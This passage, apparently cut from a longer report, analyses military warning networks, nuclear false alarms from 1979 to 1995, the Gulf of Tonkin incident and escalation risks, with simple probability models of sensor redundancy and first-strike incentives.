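Aircrews deciding whether to fly care most about the rate of mistaken engagements per sortie. The share of engagements that were mistaken matters more to an operator whose screen shows a missile, because it indicates how often warnings that crews acted on were wrong. It leaves out any false warnings that crews rejected. With so few real missiles in the sky, even a very accurate classifier can do badly by this measure.

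Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* treats the Patriot losses as a problem of picking out a few real targets from a great many possible false ones. It suggests that automation and speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, but that it might not have happened if other systems had not failed. A network can help, because a flight plan or another radar's track may identify an aircraft that has stopped answering IFF, but only if the second source is independent. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion's identification came from the battery that had made the mistake.

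Evidence that networks reduce friendly fire comes mostly from particular cases, such as the rescue at Tal Afar. The published comparison from the Air Force's trials of Link 16 did not count shots at friendly aircraft, so it cannot show whether the link reduced them. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded that persistent difficulties in getting American systems to work together raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties. That finding concerns poorly connected systems, so it is compatible with a large benefit from good connections.

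The accident record alone cannot measure that benefit. Investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down, and rarely those they spared because another ship had identified them. A fair comparison would give similar crews, with and without a working link, a realistic mix of friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft to identify, and would count every wrong shot and every hostile aircraft missed. Exercises could supply this comparison, but the results are useful only if somebody acts on them. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode IV had performed badly in many training exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that the Pentagon had never found the resolve to fix it.

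## False alarms in missile-warning networks

The crews in the last section fired within minutes of seeing a false track. Officers who watch for nuclear attack have also seen false tracks, at times thousands of them, but no government has launched a nuclear weapon in response. Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to good safeguards and how much to luck.

### How a warning reached the command posts

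Around 1980 the United States watched for Soviet missiles with satellites that detected the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. If a satellite detects a burst of heat that resembles a launch but isn't one, the radars should find no missile to track. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

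Four command posts received the warnings:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, which analysed the data;
- the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers;
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon;
- an alternate to the Pentagon's centre, in Maryland.

The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four command centers. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its conclusions. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one direct from the sensors and one from NORAD, but only NORAD's account of what the other radars detected.

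When data looked doubtful, the posts held a telephone conference. A missile display conference linked the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. By the senators' count, only four alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Two of those began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. After the rocket body set off a radar alarm, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom said the call made him "wonder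 how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The other two alarms came from NORAD's own computers.

### Test data in the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack entered NORAD's live warning system, which sent it to the other command posts as it would have a real one. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes.

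The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's new computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. This corrects newspaper accounts that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. They did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

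Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not happen in a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's figure of eight minutes is the time to NORAD's formal assessment.

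Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. He had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the commands' own reports, so his account is more likely to be correct.

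NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. Before the centre opened, test data was treated as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces one case to a radar computer that matched a simulated target to a real one, and the other to an operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly. A general was monitoring both tests, and officers recognised the errors at once.

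### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD continually sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a chip in the device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland post's showed 9,000. Nobody acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together a timeline from several official accounts, including *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology. The times are Eastern and approximate:

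| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:29 | SAC's display clears | Crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all "already impacted" | Missile display conference |
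| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | | Threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | | Conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater list three signs that convinced officers within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's officers could also tell that the 220 reported missiles had not landed.

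According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's staff could truthfully say that they saw no attack, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Even so, the alarm took 32 minutes to end. The senators write that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that type of conference also triggered protective measures, so the Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false and stayed up for several hours. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for calling the conference. He thinks the officers followed their checklists rather than their judgment, because no checklist allowed them to say that they distrusted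 the display and didn't know why it was malfunctioning. He adds that if the display had shown an AI system's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, since NORAD might not have known how the system reached it.

NORAD then installed software to catch the fault and ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. On 6 June the fault reappeared and the software did not stop it. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the Maryland post. SAC started its engines again and ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display, 13 minutes after the display conference closed. GAO lists this alarm as having led to another threat assessment conference, probably by mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says that officers kept it below that level.

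NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

Historians also disagree about the date of the most famous telephone call of the period. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and then called a third time to say that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour, since that alarm began shortly before half past two, and Odom monitored that night's conference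 call. But Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, matches the November alarm, so he may have merged the two events.

### Why the sensors must fail separately

Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, a probability of 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that both do so on the same day is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in about 27 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are shared, which makes them common-mode errors. The probability of 0.01 splits into 0.001 for faults that strike both sensors and 0.009 for faults in one sensor alone. The chance that both give a false alarm is then

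0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times higher, or about once in two and a half years. If a third sensor must also agree, it helps enormously when failures are independent and hardly at all when some are shared:

| Sensors that must agree | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 100 days | once in 100 days |
| 2 | once in 27 years | once in 2.5 years |
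| 3 | once in 2,700 years | once in 2.7 years |

These rates are invented, but they show why finding and removing shared faults matters more than adding sensors. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars were independent of each other, and neither raised the alarm. The shared part was NORAD's computers and the equipment that distributed their results, where one bad chip put a false attack on the screens of three command posts. The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error because they bypassed that equipment.

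Silence from a working sensor is also strong evidence that no attack is under way. If a satellite would detect a mass attack 99 times in 100 and gives a false alarm one day in 100, silence is 99 times as likely on a day without an attack as on a day with one. If two such sensors are independent and both are silent, the ratio is about 9,800. Silence counts for this much only if the officer knows that the sensor is working, as the officers did in November 1979.

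### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Soviet officers had less information to check a warning against on 26 September 1983. Their radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and a new satellite system was supposed to extend this to about 30. Shortly after midnight, a satellite signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that validated these warnings, judged them false.

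Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite, the base and the sun happened to be in line that night. Their explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to add a satellite that watched the same bases from a very different angle. If they are right, all five reports had the same cause, so the later ones added little evidence to the first.

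Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. But a radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon, minutes after launch. Waiting for independent confirmation from radar would have used up about half of the 30 minutes of warning the satellites were meant to provide.

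How close the incident came to war depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done with a confirmed warning. Forden and colleagues call it "all but disastrous", but they say it is unclear who could have ordered a launch, and that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Podvig, a co-author, later told Russia Matters that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If that was the practice in 1983, a false alarm could have raised the alert of Soviet forces but probably not launched them. Petrov could not be sure of this, and his superiors investigated him afterwards.

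### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators took a research rocket for a possible missile from a submarine. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the operators. According to one Russian newspaper account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

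Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the accounts. President Boris Yeltsin said he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to the military command. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the warning reached the briefcase automatically, but says that officers lowered the alert within minutes and that it reportedly never reached the missile crews.

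Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Some Russians had reasons to exaggerate the danger, since the war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation and the warning forces were resisting a takeover by another service. Yeltsin's statement is not strong evidence against Podvig's view, because Yeltsin would have said the same if the scene had been staged.

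Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles would not have settled this case, because Russian planners had considered an attack that began with one missile, whose explosion high in the atmosphere would blind their radars before the main attack. The rocket's trajectory resembled that of an American submarine missile that could do this. Operators could rule out an attack only by tracking the rocket until they saw that it was not heading for Russia, which took several of the few minutes available.

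### Tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He identified two properties that together make a system prone to serious accidents, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity allows separate faults to combine in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

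The American alarms fit the description well at the start and less well later on. Nobody expected a line test to show 2,020 missiles on a display, and under SAC's standing orders crews started bomber engines within about two minutes. After that the coupling was loose, because starting engines helps protect bombers from being destroyed on the ground but doesn't send them to attack. An attack would have required many more decisions by senior officers and civilians.

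Perrow thought that tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, while complexity calls for people on the spot to improvise, and that no organisation can do both well. On 3 June the drilled responses were quick but improvisation was slow. *Machine Failing* contrasts this view with high reliability theory, whose supporters believe that training, backup systems and a habit of reporting errors can keep hazardous systems safe. Perrow used missile warning as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators plenty of information, according to extracts in Financial Cryptography's *Normal Accident Theory* (2004).

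### When two alert systems react to each other

The political scientist Paul Bracken applied the idea of coupling to both superpowers together in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). He thought the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous twenty years had been the "shift from loose to tight coupling" between warning and response, as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Each side's sensors could now detect the other's preparations almost immediately.

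A false alarm could lead one side to start its bombers' engines and send up its airborne command posts. The other side, seeing this but not knowing the reason, might raise its own alert. The first side would then detect real enemy preparations and could mistake them for independent confirmation of the original alarm, counting the same error twice as evidence of an attack.

A simple model shows when the process dies out. Let each side answer any rise in the other's alert with a rise *g* times as large. If a false alarm raises one side's alert by 1, the other side adds *g*, the first adds *g*² more, and so on. The first side's total is

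1 + *g*² + *g*⁴ + … = 1/(1 − *g*²)

With *g* at 0.5 the total is 1.3, so the reaction adds little. At 0.9 the total is 5.3, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. The formula is only an illustration, because real alerts have a maximum and leaders can call each other. In calm times *g* is probably small, because neither side expects an attack, but a crisis raises it.

Nobody has shown that such a loop occurred in 1979 or 1980. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but only after newspapers had reported it. The National Security Archive finds it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything earlier. When journalists asked in June 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official answered only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Bracken's later *NC3 in a Multipolar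 Nuclear World* widens his argument to an interlinked system that includes the command networks of at least 18 countries, nine of them with nuclear weapons.

In the late 1970s the United States made "launch under attack" a standard option, which meant firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that this weakened an older safeguard, the practice of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already struck. A false alarm is more dangerous if leaders believe they will lose their missiles by waiting. Blair's critics point out that only the president can order a launch, but the president would be relying on the same warning and would have only minutes to decide.

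Governments can also reduce the pressure to launch early by making sure they could retaliate later. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could order a strike if nuclear weapons were exploding and nobody could reach the leaders. Because it required explosions, a radar error alone should not have set it off. Blair was still uneasy that it automated so much of the process and left the launch to a few officers in a bunker.

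### Were the safeguards good, or lucky?

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Peter Huessy, a columnist for Warrior Maven, still relies on their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. GAO was more concerned, saying in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 its witnesses told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They did not say which reactions they meant, and these could have been steps well short of a launch, such as starting bomber engines.

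In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator when the design of the warning system was at fault. Events partly support him. On 14 March 1980 Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm, but test data had passed as real twice the week before, and the chip failed in May. Still, the safeguards did improve. Officers caught the March errors at once, and no fighters took off in June.

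Sagan also pointed out that the alarms came at fortunate times. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done worse. A test and a crisis did coincide in 1962, when the US Air Force went ahead with a planned Atlas missile test over the Pacific during the Cuban missile crisis, according to a discussion of Sagan's book on Arms Control Wonk (2010). The Soviet Union had no warning satellites then. If it had, its officers would have seen a real launch, and an independent sensor would have confirmed it.

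A Hudson Institute paper discusses what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", the difficulty of telling whether a caught error is evidence of safety or of danger. The number of alarms does not resolve this difficulty. Officers recognised the five described here as false, in November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980, in 1983 and in 1995. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of disaster, all five would still have ended safely about one time in twenty, so five safe outcomes cannot rule out even a high risk per alarm.

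How each alarm ended is better evidence of safety. For the United States to launch, officers would have had to disregard satellites and radars that showed no attack, and the president would then have had to order one. A launch in 1979 or 1980 was therefore very unlikely, and Hart and Goldwater's judgment of June 1980 is reasonable. This is much weaker evidence of safety in a crisis, when officers expect an attack, some sensors may already be damaged or jammed, and a real missile test or an enemy alert could appear to confirm a false warning.

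Adding safeguards can create new faults too. The line-check message that caused the 1980 alarms was meant to confirm that the warning system worked. The American network for nuclear command and warning now has more than 200 separate systems by some estimates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

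## How networks can raise or lower the risk of escalation

The safeguards that caught the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would be weaker in a crisis or a war. Networks can make a mistaken or unwanted strike more likely in these conditions, but they also give leaders ways to hold their forces back.

### Time to check a report

A faster network leaves more time for checking only if the enemy does not speed up as well. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a headquarters needs 20 minutes to check a warning. If the warning takes 15 minutes to reach the person who decides, that person has only 15 minutes left and must decide before the check is finished. A link that delivers the warning in 5 minutes leaves 25, which is enough. But if the enemy moves its launchers closer and cuts the flight time to 20 minutes, the faster link leaves only 15 minutes again.

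Boyd's advice to act faster than the enemy adds to the pressure, because a commander who follows it may treat checking as wasted time.

### Attacks on networks that serve nuclear forces

Many satellites, radars and radio links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also detect shorter-range missiles in a regional war and help defences to intercept them. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that China or Russia would therefore have strong incentives to attack these systems in a conventional war. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways such an attack could lead towards nuclear war:

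- Crisis instability: a country that fears losing its nuclear forces, or the means of commanding them, may use them while it still can.
- Misinterpreted warning: the attacker only wants to weaken missile defences, but the target thinks the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike.
- The damage-limitation window: the United States plans for operations to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can be launched. If it is losing the sensors and links it needs for this, its leaders may feel they must act before the chance disappears.

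Acton later added a preface saying that such American operations against China or Russia would almost certainly fail. The third danger remains because political leaders might not understand this and might be reluctant to give up the option.

Computer intrusions create a similar problem, because the owner of a warning system could mistake spying for the start of a destructive attack. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains that both sides would consider attacking command systems early in a crisis because a limited or reversible cyberattack would bring a military advantage without being visible to the public. The target of such an attack does not know that the damage is temporary, even if the attacker does.

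No war between nuclear powers has tested these arguments. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had little reason to see the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack. A similar strike by the United States would look very different. It is hard to judge from American writing how Russian and Chinese officers would interpret one, so the Carnegie Endowment asked a group of Russian and Chinese analysts, including Dvorkin and Topychkanov, to join a debate that had been almost entirely American.

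### Ordinary operations that threaten vital systems

The political scientist Barry Posen examined a related danger closer to the front line. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they did not intend. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) presents nuclear pressure as a natural result of ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air.

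Air forces usually begin a campaign by attacking radars, command posts and communications to protect their bombers. In a war with the Soviet Union, some of those targets would also have protected or controlled Soviet nuclear forces. At sea, NATO would have hunted Soviet attack submarines, and its crews might have mistakenly sunk submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Posen compares an "offensive" naval strategy of sending submarines into Soviet home waters, which would have threatened the missile submarines there, with a "defensive" barrier farther south, which would have left most of them alone.

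Networks increase this danger by letting a force strike more targets. Suppose that one target in 200 also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and that reviewers spot nine out of ten of these. At 100 strikes a day, about once every 20 days the force would hit one that reviewers had missed. At 2,000 strikes a day, it would hit about one a day, even if the reviewers were just as careful. A network can also reduce the danger if somebody knows what a target is for and records this where the people choosing targets will see it.

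### Why dependence makes striking first attractive

A force that relies on its network to fight well may fight badly without it. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox. An army that uses data links only to work faster can carry on if it loses them, but one that needs them to find targets or pass orders could lose much of its strength in the first hours of a war. The Center for a New American Security, which published the report, writes that the United States might therefore have to absorb a crippling first strike or strike first to protect its digital systems (CNAS, 2016). An enemy that knows about the weakness also has a reason to attack early.

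A simple model shows how strong this temptation is. Let *q* be the chance, in a leader's judgment, that the enemy is about to attack. Let *A* be the extra loss from being struck first, and *C* the cost of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Waiting brings an expected extra loss of *qA*, and striking brings one of (1 − *q*)*C*. Striking first looks better when

*qA* > (1 − *q*)*C*

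which is the same as

*q* > *C*/(*A* + *C*)

With *C* at 9, the threshold falls as dependence on the network raises *A*:

| Extra loss from being struck first (*A*) | Chance of attack above which striking looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.50 |

A lower threshold for striking makes errors in the shared picture more dangerous. In the earlier example, a crew that counted one report twice put the chance that a contact was hostile at 80 per cent instead of the correct 17 per cent. A leader who made the same mistake about an enemy attack would wait if the threshold were 90 per cent but strike if it were 60 per cent.

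If a war could turn nuclear, *C* is far larger. With *C* at 900 and *A* at 6, the threshold is above 0.99. The paradox is therefore most dangerous when leaders believe they can keep a war conventional. The enemy can make the same calculation and prepare for an attack, which raises the first side's estimate of *q*, as in the loop between two alert systems.

The model leaves out some of a leader's options, such as waiting for a second source, spreading aircraft out, switching to backup links or telephoning the enemy. It assumes that striking first avoids the whole extra loss, but a first strike may fail or destroy only some of the enemy's weapons. It also leaves out law, allies and the blame for starting a war. Most of these simplifications make striking first look more attractive than it is. The model also takes *q* as given, though a hurried staff may badly misjudge it.

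Backup systems and practice at fighting without links lower *A*, but they require money and time. Schneider notes in *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* that such training takes time away from learning to use digital systems well. The same article defends the old technology in American nuclear command because, though inefficient, it is harder to attack through computer networks.

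*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. It describes four mechanisms, including "pressure release", in which a cyber operation gives a government a less violent way to respond, and "spark", in which the operation sets off a crisis.

### Links that restrain forces

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Kennedy and his advisers followed the ships closely and delayed intercepting Soviet vessels, which gave Moscow time to turn some of them back. On 27 October a Soviet battery shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing any battery that did this, but he held the Air Force back. An American strike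 would have been a response to an attack that Moscow had not approved.

Some of the greatest dangers of the Cuban Missile Crisis arose where communication failed. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The United States had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never received the message and had no contact with headquarters. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, until another officer calmed him.

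Messages between the two governments were also slow. A letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full from the American embassy in Moscow. By the next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev had announced tougher terms.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. They chose written messages to give translators time and to discourage hasty replies. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was an error. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet radars could show the aircraft but not their purpose. Two days later the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action, and Johnson moved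 a fleet closer to the fighting.

A hotline also helps only if both sides use it. In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani generals used theirs to agree to stop firing, although the two governments disagree about how far American pressure contributed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

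Less than two years after the Cuban crisis, some of the same American officials ordered air strikes in response to an attack that had not happened. On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats had carried out a real attack on the destroyer *Maddox*, which was gathering intelligence off the coast. South Vietnamese commandos had raided nearby islands a few days earlier as part of an American-planned programme. The only damage to the *Maddox* was a single bullet hole, and President Johnson did not retaliate. He sent a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and announced that American forces would destroy any further attackers.

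The fullest account of what followed is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. On 4 August a US Marine listening post in South Vietnam intercepted part of a message telling three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" that night. The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" could also mean a voyage. But the post sent out an urgent warning that the boats planned to attack the destroyers.

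Navy listeners in the Philippines translated the same message as an instruction about refuelling and gave it a lower priority, so their version came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. One of the three boats had been damaged in the earlier fight, and the other two were helping with the salvage.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, did not know that the warning was only an interpretation. That night, in heavy swells, radar contacts appeared for a few sweeps and vanished. When one contact seemed to turn, the crew of the *Maddox* concluded that a boat had fired a torpedo. Both ships swerved, and the sonar operators then thought they heard torpedoes every time the ships changed course. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the noise came from the ships' own propellers, reflected off the rudders. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds,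 but the pilots overhead could not find any boats.

The Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events* (1964), which still treats the attack as real, shows how the decision developed in Washington, where it was daytime:

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:13 am | The NSA telephones the Pentagon with the warning |
| 9:25 am | Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, begins a meeting that considers targets for retaliation |
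| 9:52 am | The destroyers report continuous torpedo attack |
| 1:04–2:50 pm | Over lunch, Johnson agrees to a retaliatory strike |
| 1:27 pm | Herrick reports that many contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" |
| 4:08 pm | Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, tells McNamara there is a "slight possibility" that no attack occurred |
| 4:47 pm | McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet to weigh the evidence |
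| 4:49 pm | The Pentagon sends Sharp the strike order |
| 10:43 pm | The first aircraft take off |

During the Gulf of Tonkin crisis in August 1964, Washington sent the strike order two minutes after officials began meeting to decide whether there had been an attack. Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander, passed the order on with an instruction to wait, and released the carriers only once he was satisfied that the attack had happened.

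McNamara and the chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence: a report of a searchlight with gunfire, a report of a boat's cockpit lights, an intercepted claim that the North Vietnamese had shot at two aircraft, another that they had "sacrificed" two boats, and Sharp's own judgment. Hanyok found that both intercepted items came from one NSA translation. Sharp relied on it too, saying that it "pins it down better than anything so far", according to the Department of Defense's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August*. Three of the five pieces of evidence therefore rested at least partly on the same document, a form of double counting.

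The translation was also unsound. Hanyok shows that the NSA had joined two separate North Vietnamese messages. The Navy's listeners had translated the loss as two "comrades", not two ships. The first message was timed only about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, which left little time to write, encrypt and relay a report of the battle. That message probably described the fight on 2 August. On 4 August, American listeners also intercepted no attack orders like those they had heard on 2 August. The agency's policy director disputed parts of this account in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but said that Hanyok had made an even more convincing case that there was no attack.

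### Fast reports and the wish to act

Fast reporting affected the decision to retaliate. McNamara received an unverified warning by telephone before the destroyers had reported an attack, and he was planning retaliation almost at once. At 9:55 am he told the secretary of state that he was inclined to go beyond the boats and "pick out a target of our own", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964). Most of the ships' written messages took between one and two hours to reach the Pentagon's command centre, and Sharp complained that urgent messages had "choked up the circuit". Washington therefore received the alarm before the details. If all the news had travelled slowly, the alarm and Herrick's doubts might have arrived together.

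However, lack of time was not the main reason for the strike. Sharp told the Pentagon about the doubts at 1:59 pm, more than eight hours before any aircraft took off. Herrick had suggested searching for wreckage in the morning, and the sun had been up over the gulf for about four hours by take-off. The Joint Chiefs had said that the hour of the strike made no military difference, except that fewer people would be at the bases at dawn.

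Much of the hurry came from the planned announcement. McNamara did not want to release news of an attack without saying how the United States would respond, and he did not want to reveal the response before it began. That evening he pressed Sharp for news of the launch because Johnson was waiting to address the public.

Some officials had wanted authority for wider action before August. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution* says the administration had drafted a resolution some weeks earlier to give the president broad powers to use force. Congress passed such a resolution on 7 August. Johnson had also promised in public to destroy any new attackers, and he was running for election against Barry Goldwater, who favoured a tougher policy.

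Historians disagree about how eager Johnson was to escalate. The National Security Archive (2004) says the administration used the incident as a pretext for the resolution. Truthout's *The Real Tonkin Gulf Deception Wasn't by Lyndon Johnson* blames his advisers, who took months more to persuade him to begin sustained bombing. His restraint after the real attack on 2 August suggests that he was not looking for any excuse to strike. HistoryNet reports that within days he was saying the sailors had been shooting at flying fish. Early reports let officials commit themselves before they had good evidence, and politics then made it hard for them to change course.

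### How often accidents lead to war

Few military accidents have led to escalation. Iran did not widen its conflict with the United States after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the two governments settled the matter in 11 days. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not fire back.

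CNAS (2024) finds few wars that broke out without the approval of political leaders. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, questions whether accidental war is a useful idea, because modern research suggests that even the First World War, the usual example, began through deliberate choices.

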